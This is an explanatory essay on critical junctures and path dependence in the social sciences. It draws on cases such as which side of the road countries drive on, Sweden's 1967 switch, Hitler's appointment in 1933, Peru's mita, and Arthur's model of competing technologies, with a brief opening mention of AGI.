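# Critical junctures and path dependence in technology, and whether advanced AI has such moments

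## What do "critical juncture" and "path dependence" mean?

A critical juncture is a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect how something turns out. An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the sequence of earlier events and not only on present conditions. Social scientists often combine the two ideas to explain how a choice made during a critical juncture sets a course and path dependence keeps later generations on it. Political scientists have explained party systems and welfare states this way, and economists have used path dependence to explain why one technology drives out its rivals.

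People who expect a turning point in artificial intelligence usually have one of two developments in mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability caused by AI doing AI research. Whether either would be a critical juncture depends on what the term covers, which is easier to see in a more ordinary case, the side of the road on which people drive.

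### An island without a rule of the road

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where cars all arrive at about the same time. Drivers may use either side of the road and have no preference for left or right. At first some drive on the left and some on the right. But each side becomes safer, and so more attractive, as more drivers choose it. Once chance puts one side far enough ahead, the remaining drivers join it, until everyone drives on the same side.

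Economists call this property increasing returns, meaning that an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Many things have diminishing returns instead. Hydroelectric power, one of Arthur's examples, gets more expensive as it spreads because good dam sites run out. Early accidents average out when returns are diminishing, but when returns are increasing, even a small one can decide the result.

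Arthur drew four lessons from the island. The winning side need not be the better one. Once it has won, it is very hard to dislodge. Even an observer who knew every driver's preferences could not have predicted the winner, since the outcome might depend on a dog running into the road or the timing of a traffic light. Afterwards, nobody can easily say why that side won, though it would be a mistake to assume it won because it was better.

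He called the dog and the traffic light "small events", and considered them random only in the sense that the observer doesn't know about them. Somebody with infinitely detailed information about the island could presumably have predicted the result. Path dependence therefore requires early events that are too small for anyone's model to include to have a lasting effect, but those events don't have to be pure chance.

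The drivers on the island end up in lock-in, a state in which one option has become very hard to displace, whether or not it is the best. It lasts without police enforcement. H. Peyton Young's *The Economics of Convention* (1996) describes a convention as behaviour that is customary, expected and self-enforcing, and gives the rules of the road as an example. Each person has good reason to conform as long as everyone else does. Even a driver who became convinced that the other side was better would be in danger if they switched alone. For the same reason, Arthur thought that small inducements to individual drivers, such as a payment for changing sides, would probably fail.

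### Paris in 1794

Real countries have rarely chosen a side of the road this way. In *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), the political scientists Capoccia and Kelemen object to the island example. By their account, some years of uncertainty in France ended when the authorities in Paris introduced a keep-right rule in 1794. Napoleon's conquests then spread the rule to Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Germany, Poland and beyond. Drivers were following a choice their rulers had made. Capoccia and Kelemen think this is the usual pattern in politics, where leaders, officials and judges have far more say than anyone else, and that a model of many small, equal choices hides it.

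They therefore defined critical junctures as relatively short periods with a "substantially heightened probability that agents' choices will affect the outcome of interest". "Short" means brief compared with the path-dependent process that follows, and "heightened" means higher than before or after the period.

To apply the definition, one has to name a unit of analysis, meaning the institution, technology or outcome for which the period is said to be critical. This is necessary because a revolution can leave many institutions unchanged, and an institution can have a critical juncture when little else is changing. For example, the upheaval in France in 1794 is not by itself evidence that the year was critical for traffic.

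The definition also rests on contingency, meaning that the outcome could realistically have been different given the conditions beforehand. Capoccia and Kelemen describe studying contingency with a phrase from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, as the study of "what happened in the context of what could have happened". Capoccia later distinguished contingency from randomness in his handbook chapter *Critical Junctures*. Earlier conditions limit the options, but the people in charge have real choices within those limits.

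By that standard, the Paris example is weaker than it looks. The earlier conditions were largely the kinds of wagons on eighteenth-century roads. Brian Lucas's *Which side of the road do they drive on?* is a hobbyist's compilation that relies on Peter Kincaid's history *The Rule of the Road*, the source Capoccia and Kelemen also cite. It explains that a postilion rides the left rear horse with the whip in the right hand, and can best judge the gap to oncoming traffic by keeping right. A driver seated on the wagon sits at its right-hand end, and does better keeping left. Carts and postilions dominated French traffic, and Lucas concludes that France had probably always kept right. If so, the rule of 1794 put an existing habit into law, and the choice in Paris decided very little. It is also unclear how widely the rule was followed, since Edward Planta wrote in 1827 that the coachmen of Paris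 had no established rule at all.

The conquered countries are a better example of a critical juncture. Lucas accepts that Napoleon forced them to conform to French practice, although historians looking for documentary proof had found none by 1999. If he did, a few years of occupation made possible a change in the Dutch or German rule that local wagons and habits had not. Whether events are a critical juncture can therefore depend on which country's rule is being studied, since the same events may only formalize existing practice elsewhere.

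### Sweden in 1967

Swedes had kept to the left since about 1734, although Norway and Finland, their neighbours by land, both came to keep right. *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, David M. Baldwin's account for the US Bureau of Public Roads, describes the switch. A bill to change sides had failed in Parliament at least forty years earlier, and in a 1955 plebiscite 83 percent voted to stay on the left. Parliament nevertheless voted almost six to one for the change in May 1963, and the country switched at 5 a.m. on Sunday, September 3, 1967. Nearly two months later, 57 percent of Swedes favoured the change and 20 percent opposed it.

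The cost estimates that Baldwin collected give an idea of how lock-in deepens.

| Year of estimate | Cost of switching (million kronor) |
|---|---|
| 1943 | about 16 |
| 1946 | about 27 |
| 1959 | 215 |
| 1967 | over 600 |

Inflation presumably explains part of the rise. But more than half of the final bill went on converting buses, streetcars and other vehicles, and about 40 percent went on streets and traffic controls. Sweden had been adding to its stock of all these for decades, so each year of driving on the left made switching more expensive. Even so, the final bill was only about 5 percent of what the country spent on motor transport in a year.

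Sweden had still been locked in as Arthur meant it, because drivers acting one by one could not escape, but its parliament could move two million vehicles on the same morning. How firmly an outcome is locked in depends on who is trying to change it and how many people they can get to switch at once.

Increasing returns had also begun to work against Sweden's rule of driving on the left, because more people were driving across northern Europe, where most drivers kept to the right. About 1.5 million vehicles crossed the Swedish border in 1955, and forecasters expected 15 to 20 million in 1970. According to the economist John Kay, about thirty countries have switched sides since the First World War, almost all of them to the right, and where two standards meet, the one used in the larger and more powerful area tends to prevail.

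### Three claims in one definition

Anyone who calls a period a critical juncture is making three claims about it, and each claim needs its own evidence.

One condition is that choices matter more than usual. A decision must have had a better chance of altering the particular outcome than similar decisions earlier or later. Large effects alone are not enough, because powerful people make decisions with large effects all the time. Sweden's Parliament had the legal power to change which side of the road people drove on in 1943, just as it did in 1963, so anyone arguing that 1963 was a critical juncture has to identify some other constraint that had loosened in between.

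Another is that the period is short relative to its legacy, the lasting effect that people attribute to it. Capoccia and Kelemen allow that a decade might be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for an outcome one year later. They add that absolute length matters too, because the longer a fluid period lasts, the more likely old constraints are to return and narrow people's choices again.

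The effects also have to last. This is only implicit in the definition, which requires that later choices have less influence because earlier ones now constrain them. Increasing returns are one possible source of that constraint. The effects don't have to be permanent. Sweden's left-hand traffic ended in a single morning, but it had lasted more than two centuries and would count as a long legacy by any ordinary measure.

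Influential choices, a short period and lasting results can easily occur without one another. For example, a new government may have unusual freedom to act for six months, but its successor may repeal the laws it passes. A technology's early developers may have unusual influence with lasting results, but that influence may last two generations.

### Slow paths and tipping points

Path dependence can also arise without a critical juncture. The American rule of the road is a likely example. Richard F. Weingroff's history for the US Federal Highway Administration, *On The Right Side of the Road* (2023), reports an earlier official's finding that right-hand travel predominated from the first colonial settlements. Conestoga wagons reinforced the habit from about 1750 because their drivers controlled them from the left. Pennsylvania wrote the rule into one turnpike's charter in 1792, New York applied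 it to all public highways in 1804, and every state followed it by the Civil War.

No one's decision at any point in that century mattered much more than usual, but the order of events still mattered. According to Lucas, Kincaid argued that stagecoaches, which suit driving on the left, came to America too late to change a practice that postilions and carts had already established. Lucas himself thinks the English colonies almost certainly began on the left and changed gradually after independence. If so, the drift was different, but there was still no moment of decision. Weingroff quotes the Australian historian M. G. Lay, who found no technical reason to prefer either side.

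The imaginary island is a borderline case. Its first few drivers have more influence than its last few, so on a literal reading its early days might qualify as a critical juncture. Capoccia and Kelemen treat it as a different kind of beginning, because each choice is tiny and goes one way or the other largely at random, with nobody directing the outcome.

A tipping point, the threshold at which a slowly accumulating cause produces rapid change, differs from a critical juncture. The two can look alike because an old arrangement can give way quickly in both. But when a cause builds up over many years, the outcome becomes steadily more likely, and there is no short period in which decisions are especially likely to make a difference. Capoccia and Kelemen concede that action just before the threshold might have held off the change, but they still deny that a tipping point is a critical juncture.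 A critical juncture is defined by how much influence decisions have, not by how fast change happens, and some critical junctures, the near misses, end with the old arrangement still in place.

Sweden could be read either way. If growing cross-border traffic would have forced the switch within a decade or two, whoever was in Parliament, then 1963 was roughly the tipping point. If rising costs would soon have put the switch out of reach, then Parliament's choice mattered a great deal. Cost can defeat a switch, as it helped to do in Britain, which considered changing sides in the late 1960s but rejected the idea as unsafe and too expensive. But unlike Britain, Sweden bordered two countries that drove on the right, so the tipping-point reading seems somewhat more likely.

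### Where the ideas came from

The two ideas come from different disciplines. Capoccia and Kelemen trace the critical juncture, the political idea, to Karl Polanyi, who in 1944 divided the history of the market economy into "critical periods" and "connecting stretches of time". In 1967 Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan explained Western Europe's party systems by three "crucial junctures" in each nation's past. Path dependence came from economics, through Paul David's 1985 article on the QWERTY keyboard and through Arthur's work. Four leading journals rejected Arthur's 1983 paper over six years, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* page. Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier combined the two ideas in 1991. They compared how eight Latin American countries had brought organised labour into politics, some through the state and others through a party, and argued that this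 difference shaped the countries' regimes long afterwards.

The borrowing from economics led researchers to start from the moment of choice and consider the paths that people might plausibly have taken instead. Lipset and Rokkan, by Capoccia's account, had worked backwards from existing party systems. Some scholars think the newer approach gives too much weight to choice. Dan Slater and Erica Simmons stress differences between countries that existed before the juncture, and Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe junctures as shocks that magnify small institutional differences until nations diverge. In their view, a short period can have effects that last for centuries even though the decisions people made during it explain rather little.

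## How can a past period be shown to have been a critical juncture?

Political scientists disagree about what a historian has to find before calling a past period a critical juncture, including whether anything has to have changed.

### Change, choice and near misses

Ruth and David Collier, in their Latin American study, defined a critical juncture as a period of significant change that takes different forms in different countries and is hypothesized to leave different legacies. David Collier has kept the legacy requirement, which Collier and Munck (2017) state in *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges* as "no legacy, no critical juncture". James Mahoney, who studied the political development of Central America, gave more weight to choice. In his definition, people at a critical juncture adopt one of two or more available options, and going back then becomes progressively harder.

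Capoccia and Kelemen dropped the requirement that a critical juncture produce change, so they count near misses. The survival of the old arrangement doesn't prove that the outcome was settled all along. Capoccia's research on European democracies between the world wars includes near misses, since he studied countries where democracy survived a crisis as well as countries where it collapsed. A researcher who looked only at the collapses might notice that quarrelling coalitions preceded all of them, and never learn that equally quarrelsome coalitions preceded the survivals.

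Capoccia and Kelemen ask for evidence that change was plausible and that the people in charge considered it before rejecting it, because near misses would be too easy to find if any failed proposal counted. Sweden's lopsided vote in 1955 against switching sides of the road would presumably fail that test.

The better definition depends on the question. Someone who wants to know where an existing institution came from can reasonably count only periods that produced a change and left a legacy. But someone who wants to know whether choices mattered more than usual needs to include the near misses too, because leaving them out biases the sample towards periods in which the old order was weak.

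A shock is different from the juncture that may follow it. In Collier and Munck's example, the attacks of September 11, 2001 were the shock, and the remaking of American security law afterwards is the candidate for a critical juncture. Some very large shocks lead to no juncture for the outcome being studied. The Colliers concluded that even the Great Depression did not directly contribute to the labour politics they were explaining.

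Their own junctures lasted nine to twenty-three years. Hogan (2019), in *The Critical Juncture Concept's Evolving Capacity to Explain Policy Change*, objects that the longest, in Peru, looks more like incremental change.

### Loosened constraints and earlier differences

In *What is a Critical Juncture?* (2009), Hillel Soifer proposes a way to identify when a juncture starts and ends by separating two kinds of cause. Permissive conditions loosen the constraints that normally limit what people or chance events can do. Productive conditions determine the outcome while those constraints are loose. The juncture lasts as long as the permissive conditions do. If no productive conditions appear in that time, the crisis passes and the old arrangement continues.

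Hogan's detailed study of Mexico in 1982 shows how the distinction works and where it gets difficult. For decades Mexican governments had protected domestic industry from imports, and in the late 1970s they paid for rapid growth with oil revenue and foreign loans. Then oil prices fell and interest rates rose. In August 1982 the government announced that it could not meet its next interest payments. Miguel de la Madrid, who won that year's presidential election, set out to halve the budget deficit, sell public enterprises and open the economy to foreign trade and investment. Hogan argues that the debt crisis alone would not have produced this change. Mexicans also had to lose faith in the old economic ideas, and a group of politicians had to unite behind new ones.

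In Soifer's terms, the crisis and the loss of faith were permissive conditions, and de la Madrid's programme was a productive one. But Hogan also reports that foreign credit had dried up and that the outgoing government had already negotiated a bailout from the International Monetary Fund. The crisis weakened support for old ideas, but it also left the new president with few affordable options. Mexico's policy change was large, quick and lasting, but it is still unclear how much of it de la Madrid could have refused.

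Slater and Simmons use the term "critical antecedents" for earlier differences that combine with events during the juncture to send countries in different directions. The Colliers' research contains a good candidate. In some Latin American countries, landowners were already losing control over the peasants before the state tried to bring organised labour into politics, while in others their control was intact. According to Collier and Munck, this difference matched, to a substantial degree, differences in how governments later dealt with the unions. The closer such a match is, the less is left for decisions during the juncture to explain.

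Capoccia replies that favourable conditions often lead to no change until somebody acts on them. People in Britain had demanded parliamentary reform since the middle of the eighteenth century, more loudly in hard times and less so in wartime, yet the Reform Act came only in 1832. Thomas Ertman, whose account Capoccia follows, attributes much of this to personal choices by two Tory leaders, Peel and Wellington.

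Another of his examples comes from Stathis Kalyvas's work on Catholic political parties. France had the right conditions for such a party in the late nineteenth century, but none formed. Where Catholic parties did form, both the Church and conservative politicians had opposed creating them, and the parties grew out of the steps each took against anticlerical liberals. Decisions can evidently matter a great deal even when nobody gets the result they wanted.

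These cases refute the view that antecedents settle everything, but they don't show how much antecedents usually settle. Collier and Munck report Thad Dunning's advice to stop building an answer into the definition of a critical juncture and to investigate each case instead.

### A measure of criticalness

Two historians may each make a good argument that a different period was critical for the same outcome. Capoccia and Kelemen suggested comparing such claims with a score:

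criticalness = [(P1 − P0) / (1 − ln P1)] × ln(T1 / T0)

P0 is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P1 is its probability afterwards. T0 is the length of the juncture, T1 is the time from its end to the outcome, and ln is the natural logarithm.

The numerator is the rise in probability. The denominator equals 1 if the juncture made the outcome certain and grows as P1 falls, so a juncture scores higher the closer it came to making the outcome certain. The last term compares the juncture's length with the time that followed. It is zero if the two are equal and negative if the juncture was longer. The logarithm keeps remote events from scoring highest merely because they happened long ago.

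Capoccia and Kelemen wanted the score to capture the intuition that a decision taken years before an outcome that raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.6 seems more critical than one taken hours before that raises it from 0.9 to 0.95. They gave no exact durations, so those in the table are illustrative. The near miss in the last row is also invented.

| Case | P0 | P1 | T0 | T1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
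| Early decision | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1 year | 10 years | about 0.76 |
| Late decision | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 hour | 5 hours | about 0.08 |
| Near miss | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1 year | 10 years | about 1.04 |

For the early decision, the calculation is 0.5 divided by 1.51, multiplied by 2.30. In the near miss, the outcome is that the old arrangement still exists ten years later. The probability of that outcome was 0.9 before the crisis, fell to 0.4 during it, and returned to 0.9 afterward. P0 has to be the lowest probability, because comparing only before and after would show no change and give a score of zero.

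Capoccia and Kelemen call the formula a heuristic device and don't suggest that historians should calculate scores. Nobody knows the probabilities, and the score depends heavily on dates that historians dispute. If the early decision in the table took three years instead of one, its score would fall from 0.76 to about 0.40.

A deeper problem is that the formula contains no term for choice. Suppose a failed harvest raises the probability of a revolution from 0.1 to 0.6 whatever the king's ministers do. That year gets the same score as one in which the harvest was fine and the ministers caused the same rise by imposing a tax. But Capoccia and Kelemen's own definition concerns the influence of people's choices, so only the year of the tax fits it. Isolating choice would require holding the circumstances fixed and comparing the probability of revolution under each option the ministers had. If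 the probability is 0.6 with or without the tax, their decision was unimportant, even if the year was eventful.

García-Montoya and Mahoney (2019), in *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, come closer to this by requiring a critical event to be both contingent and causally important, which is a stricter standard. An event is contingent if there was good reason not to expect it, which they measure by the share of possible worlds in which it doesn't happen. It is causally important if it comes close to being necessary or sufficient for the outcome. They require a figure well above 50 percent for either necessity or sufficiency, and well above zero for both. This standard excludes events that were bound to happen, but an unexpected storm could meet it as easily as an unexpected decision, so it can't replace evidence about the decision-makers.

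### What could have happened in January 1933

Evidence that a past period was a critical juncture usually comes from counterfactual analysis, in which historians ask what would have followed if someone had acted differently. Historians long dismissed this as a parlour game. In response, its defenders follow the minimal-rewrite rule and change as little of the historical record as possible. The best alternatives to examine are available options that decision-makers discussed and narrowly rejected, which can be as well documented as the ones they chose. The consequences must also follow soon enough that other conditions could plausibly have stayed the same.

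Capoccia and Kelemen take as their model Henry Ashby Turner's book *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power* (1996), about the month before Hitler became chancellor of Germany on January 30, 1933. Turner thought that by that January the Weimar Republic could no longer return to full democracy, and that imagining such a return would mean changing the events of several earlier years. He instead considered a military government, which was still possible.

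Turner then asked whether the people involved were free to choose it. He counted barely a dozen who mattered. If powerful interests had been secretly directing them, replacing any one of the dozen would have changed little, and the month would not have been critical. Turner drew largely on documents unavailable to earlier historians and concluded that these men could act "according to their own predilections".

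Turner also had to show that another decision would have changed the outcome. The army was strong enough to keep order and push the Nazis to the margins, many officers disliked Hitler, and the Nazi party was losing votes. He inferred from this that a military regime could have lasted.

Turner's argument about freedom is stronger than his argument about consequences because it rests on records of what people did and wrote. The argument about consequences is a forecast, and it gets weaker the further it goes past January 30. Turner gives good reason to think that Hitler might not have become chancellor that month, but describing Europe in 1939 under German generals requires changing much more of the history.

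García-Montoya and Mahoney's standard suggests also looking for the smallest change to history that removes the event but leaves the outcome. If the same dozen men would probably have appointed Hitler in April after refusing him in January, the January decision mattered less than it seems to. The Nazis' falling share of the vote makes a later appointment somewhat less likely, since delay might have weakened Hitler's claim to office.

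Capoccia and Kelemen rate January 1933 as highly critical, partly because one month is so short compared with the twelve years the regime lasted. But their formula defines T1 as the time until the outcome, and the outcome they name is a fully consolidated Nazi regime. If consolidation was complete by August 1934, when Hitler took over the powers of the presidency, T1 is about eighteen months instead of 144, and the time term drops from roughly 5.0 to 2.9. January 1933 still scores high, but the size of the drop shows why the outcome must be stated exactly.

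If two similar countries face the same crisis and their leaders decide differently, each country's history can show what might have happened in the other. The comparison is less clean when the crises happen years apart, because the later leaders can learn from the earlier crisis. Politicians who faced a fascist party late in the 1930s, for example, knew what had happened in Italy and Germany.

### The case for gradual change

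Some scholars doubt that historians should be looking for decisive months or years. Wolfgang Streeck, Kathleen Thelen and Mahoney argue that institutions often change radically without any juncture, though Mahoney had earlier done much to develop the idea of choice points. In Capoccia's summary, they see an institution as a place where groups with different interests keep fighting over the rules, so it never really settles. Reformers may add to it piece by piece (layering), or people may reinterpret the existing rules to serve a new purpose (conversion). Each step looks minor, but after several decades the institution may be unrecognisable.

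They also object that path dependence was developed to explain why institutions stay the same, so it can explain change only as the result of an outside shock. Capoccia accepts that gradual change is very common and that the evidence for it is broad.

The European Union is a useful test because both views have been applied to it at length. Over five decades, an organisation founded on treaties between states acquired something close to a federal constitution. Most scholars of EU law describe this process as gradual, but Capoccia and Kelemen looked for critical junctures in it and compared two candidates.

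In two rulings in 1963 and 1964, the European Court of Justice held that European law gives individuals rights they can use in national courts and that it overrides conflicting national law. The later legal order required these doctrines. But national courts and governments accepted them slowly, and they were not established everywhere until 1979. The court also had a lasting interest in extending European law and a steady supply of cases, so if the judges had held back in 1963, they might well have issued the same rulings a few years later.

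The other candidate was Article 177 of the Treaty of Rome, which allows a national court to ask the European court how to interpret European law. A low-level German customs official suggested it during the negotiations, and the governments that agreed to it did not foresee its effects. It supplied the European court with cases, and national judges and private litigants soon had their own reasons for sending more. Capoccia and Kelemen conclude that the adoption of Article 177 was a critical juncture and that the two rulings probably were not. Judges with many cases have new chances every year to make a ruling they did not make before, while treaty negotiators rarely get another chance to add a provision they left out.

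A gradualist could fairly answer that Article 177 did very little on the day it was signed. It became important because thousands of people spent decades using a technical procedure for a purpose its drafters had not intended, which looks much like conversion. Capoccia and Kelemen say they have not fully explored how far the article alone raised the odds of what followed. The two accounts are compatible if the article made the later process possible and that process explains most of the outcome, but then calling the article's adoption "critical" means less than it first seemed to. García-Montoya and Mahoney regard it as an open empirical question how often each kind of explanation is right.

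In some places, even a dramatic reform has little lasting effect. Steven Levitsky and Victoria Murillo, whose work Capoccia reviews, point out that governments in much of the developing world fail to enforce formal rules or keep replacing them. People who expect a rule to disappear don't invest in skills or organisations that depend on it, so the rule remains easy to overturn.

### Measuring a legacy in Peru

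Economists have tried to measure legacies directly. Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, studied the mita, a system of forced labour that the Spanish government imposed in 1573 and abolished in 1812. It required more than 200 indigenous communities in Peru and Bolivia to each send one-seventh of their adult men to the silver mines at Potosí or the mercury mines at Huancavelica. Communities on the other side of the mita's boundary owed nothing.

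Dell compared districts on the two sides of the mita boundary, a method called regression discontinuity. If nothing else changes abruptly at the boundary, the exempt districts show roughly what the others would have been like without the mita. Much of the boundary follows the steep edge of the Andes, where altitude and population also change abruptly, so she used only a stretch in southern Peru where they do not. Officials had drawn that stretch mainly by distance from the mines. Records from just before 1573 also show no difference in tax rates or population between the two sides.

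She found large differences some two centuries after the mita was abolished. In a 2001 survey, household consumption was about 25 percent lower in the districts that had been subject to it. In a census of the heights of schoolchildren aged six to nine, stunted growth was about 6 percentage points more common in those districts.

Dell also traced how the effect might have lasted. The colonial government did not want landowners competing with the mines for workers, so it restricted large estates in mita districts. Most estates formed outside those districts, and their owners had secure title and the political connections to obtain roads. Those roads still help small farmers reach markets, even though the estates were broken up in the 1970s. Inside the mita districts, land was held communally until soon after the mita ended, when the Peruvian government abolished communal tenure without giving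 peasants titles they could enforce. Confiscations and rebellions followed.

This is much better evidence of a lasting effect than a narrative could supply, but it doesn't show that 1573 was a critical juncture. The mita ran for almost 240 years, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the decision to create it from the effect of enforcing it for so long. Part of the damage seems to come from the later decision about land titles, which another government might have made differently.

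Studies of this general kind, which link conditions in a place today to its distant past, also face a statistical objection. In *The standard errors of persistence*, Kelly (2019) re-examined 27 of them, replacing the historical variable in each with artificial noise that had a geographical pattern but no meaning. In most of the studies, the noise often fitted the modern data better than the historical variable had.

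Neighbouring places tend to resemble one another, so a hundred similar villages in one valley provide far less independent information than a hundred scattered ones. A standard analysis that treats them as separate will understate the uncertainty in its results. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, demonstrated this by simulating 250 towns with two unrelated variables that each followed a geographic pattern. The usual test should find a significant relationship about 5 percent of the time, but it found one in 38 percent of their simulations.

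They then took a leading result from each of 30 published studies and corrected for geographical trends and for the tendency of neighbouring places to resemble each other. Most of the original results had appeared to have odds of a thousand to one or more against arising by chance alone. After the correction, two remained significant at the 5 percent level and two more at the 10 percent level.

A result that is no longer significant may still be true, and Conley and Kelly say of history's legacies that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand". They tested one regression from each study, and other results in the same study may hold up better. They insist that they are not trying to disprove any particular study.

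The criticism applies less strongly to Dell's work, which they cite as a notable example of the literature. She compared districts near a common boundary and controlled for their location, which accounts for many broad geographical trends, and the records from before 1573 make it less likely that the two sides had always differed. But neighbouring districts on each side of the boundary still resemble each other, and she had only one stretch of one boundary to study. The true effect could therefore be much larger or smaller than 25 percent.

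## How does an early lead lock in a technology?

Dell traced one legacy through particular roads and land titles, while Arthur wanted to explain in general why early accidents sometimes have lasting effects. His 1983 paper contains a model of two competing technologies that is simple enough to work through by hand.

### Two technologies and two kinds of adopter

Suppose people replace their old equipment one after another, in random order, and each must choose between two new technologies, A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Nobody can wait or switch later, and no company owns either technology. Each technology gets better as more people adopt it, because makers and users learn from experience. In an encyclopedia article on path dependence, Douglas Puffert gives payoffs adapted from a later version of Arthur's model.

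| Earlier adoptions of the technology | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to people who prefer it | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Payoff to people who prefer the other one | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |

Each earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its payoff. Someone who prefers B gives up 2 points by taking A, so they will take A only if it leads by more than 20 adoptions. For example, if 80 people have adopted A and 59 have adopted B, a person who prefers B gets 16 from A and 15.9 from B. From then on everyone chooses A, which widens its lead further.

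If payoffs fell with each adoption instead, even people who preferred A would choose B once A had a large lead, and the market would approach an even split, as Arthur showed. Lock-in also requires a technology to keep improving for long enough. If it stopped improving after 15 adoptions, a lead would add at most 1.5 points, too little to overcome a 2-point preference, and both technologies would survive.

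### A window that closes

Until one side is far enough ahead, each new adopter is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. Mathematicians call this a random walk, and they call the two leads at which it ends absorbing barriers.

The figures below are a calculation from Puffert's table. They assume that a person who finds the two technologies equally good picks the leader, so a lead of exactly 20 is enough. A's chance of winning at any point is the average of its chances one step ahead and one step behind. It therefore rises in a straight line, from zero when A trails by 20 to certainty when A leads by 20:

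chance that A wins = (20 + A's lead) / 40

average number of adoptions until lock-in = 400 − (A's lead)²

| A's lead | Chance that A wins | Average adoptions until lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 25% | 300 |
| 0 | 50% | 400 |
| 10 | 75% | 300 |
| 19 | 97.5% | 39 |
| 20 | 100% | 0 |

From an even start, lock-in takes 400 adoptions on average, but the range is wide. About half of such races would end within 300 adoptions, and about 6 percent would still be open after 1,000. (If people who were indifferent kept to their original preference, the barrier would be 21 and the average 441.)

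While the race is still open, each extra adoption changes a technology's chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points, whether it is the fifth or the five-hundredth. Once the lead has passed 20, one more adoption in either direction has no effect. Early adopters have more influence only because they are more likely to choose before then.

Lock-in alone therefore creates a window of influence that eventually closes, but not a brief peak in influence. It explains why choices matter less after the race, but calling the race a critical juncture also requires explaining why they mattered less before it. Perhaps an older technology was still good enough that nobody was choosing a replacement. The window's length is also measured in adoptions, which might take decades for power stations and a day for a phone app.

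With other kinds of increasing returns, the earliest events do have the most influence. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) describes an urn containing one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The first draw changes the expected final share of red balls by about 17 percentage points, while the hundredth typically changes it by about half a point. Pierson concludes that earlier events in such processes matter much more than later ones. That is true of the urn, but in Arthur's race each event has the same influence until the point where further events have none.

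The outcome is also much more predictable if more adopters prefer one technology from the start. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix that treats the model as a gambling problem, gives the formula for this case. If 51 percent of adopters prefer technology A, A wins about 69 percent of the time. If 55 percent prefer A, it wins about 98 percent of the time, and one extra adoption at the start changes its chance of winning by only a third of a percentage point. Small accidents matter most in close contests, so a historian who credits an accident with a technology's success needs evidence that the contest was close.

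Arthur thought timing was "all-important" for governments too. With Puffert's payoffs, a permanent subsidy of 0.5 for A from the start would raise its chance of winning from 50 to 62.5 percent. Once B led by 100, the same subsidy would have no effect, because even people who preferred A would need a subsidy of more than 8 points to choose it. A subsidy large enough to revive the losing technology may drive out the winning one, so Arthur doubted that governments could use subsidies to keep two such technologies in balance.

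### When everyone chooses the worse option

Neither technology in that race is better for everyone. Arthur also considered a case where all adopters are alike and one technology starts out worse but improves faster.

| Earlier adoptions of the technology | 0 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first person can get 10 from A or 4 from B and chooses A. That makes A even more attractive to the next person, and nobody ever tries B. If a hundred people adopt A, their payoffs add up to 1,450, counting ten people at each step of the full table. Each person chose the option with the higher payoff at the time, but the total would have been 1,750 if they had all chosen B.

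Because the adopters are identical, A wins every time, whatever order they arrive in. People can therefore become locked into a poor technology without any path dependence. In the race with two kinds of adopter, the winner does depend on the order of arrival, although neither technology is better for everyone. David, in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, likewise concludes that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for markets to fail.

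Someone could still change the outcome by paying early adopters to choose B, but the price would rise gradually the longer they waited. If payoffs rise evenly between the columns, making B competitive would take about 63 points spread over 20 people at the start, about 207 points over 37 people after 50 people had adopted A, and about 435 points over 54 people after 100 had. Sweden's estimates of the cost of changing sides of the road rose in much the same way.

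### What makes a lead last

Pierson lists four sources of increasing returns that Arthur identified. High set-up costs make it cheaper to expand an existing option than to start a new one. People learn by using a technology, and they benefit when others use the same one. They also try to pick the technology most likely to win, which improves its chances.

According to Puffert's summary of his early articles, Paul David identified three conditions that together can keep a technology in place: the parts of the system depend on one another, people gain from using a common technique, and investments are hard to reverse. A railway meets all three, because wheels must fit the track, neighbouring lines benefit from sharing a gauge, and track is expensive to replace.

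Durability alone preserves an old technology only until the equipment wears out, but the need for compatibility can preserve it for longer. The parts of a railway wear out at different times, and each replacement has to fit what remains, so gradual change is impractical and the gauge can outlast every original rail and wheel. A company could replace everything at once, but its trains would no longer run on its neighbours' lines unless the other owners changed too. Popularity alone is poor evidence of lock-in, because a shopper can switch from a popular brand of soap without replacing anything else or coordinating with other buyers.

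### Why politics may be harder to change than markets

Pierson argues that politics is especially prone to increasing returns. Political action is mostly collective, so joining a new party makes sense only if enough others will join too. Laws also apply to people who dislike them, who usually can't leave as easily as a dissatisfied customer can, so they learn skills and make plans that depend on the existing rules. A group in power can rewrite those rules to make itself stronger. Pierson thinks this source of path dependence is distinct from those Arthur discussed. Politics is also so hard to interpret that people tend to fit new evidence into beliefs they already hold.

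He also thinks political mistakes are harder to correct. A failing government agency rarely has a competitor that can take its customers, and officials have no measure of success as clear as profit. Politicians often have little reason to look beyond the next election. In 1981 an adviser asked David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, to address the long-term finances of Social Security, and Stockman declined to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem". People who design institutions also often deliberately make them hard to change, either to restrain their opponents or to make their own promises believable.

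Pierson claims that politics is harder to change than markets. His evidence includes Theda Skocpol's research on American voluntary associations that had at some time enrolled more than 1 percent of the population, or half that for single-sex groups. Of 40 founded before 1900, ten were still above that threshold a century or more after their founding. This shows that political and civic organisations can last a long time, but Pierson gives no comparable figure for companies, so his claim rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

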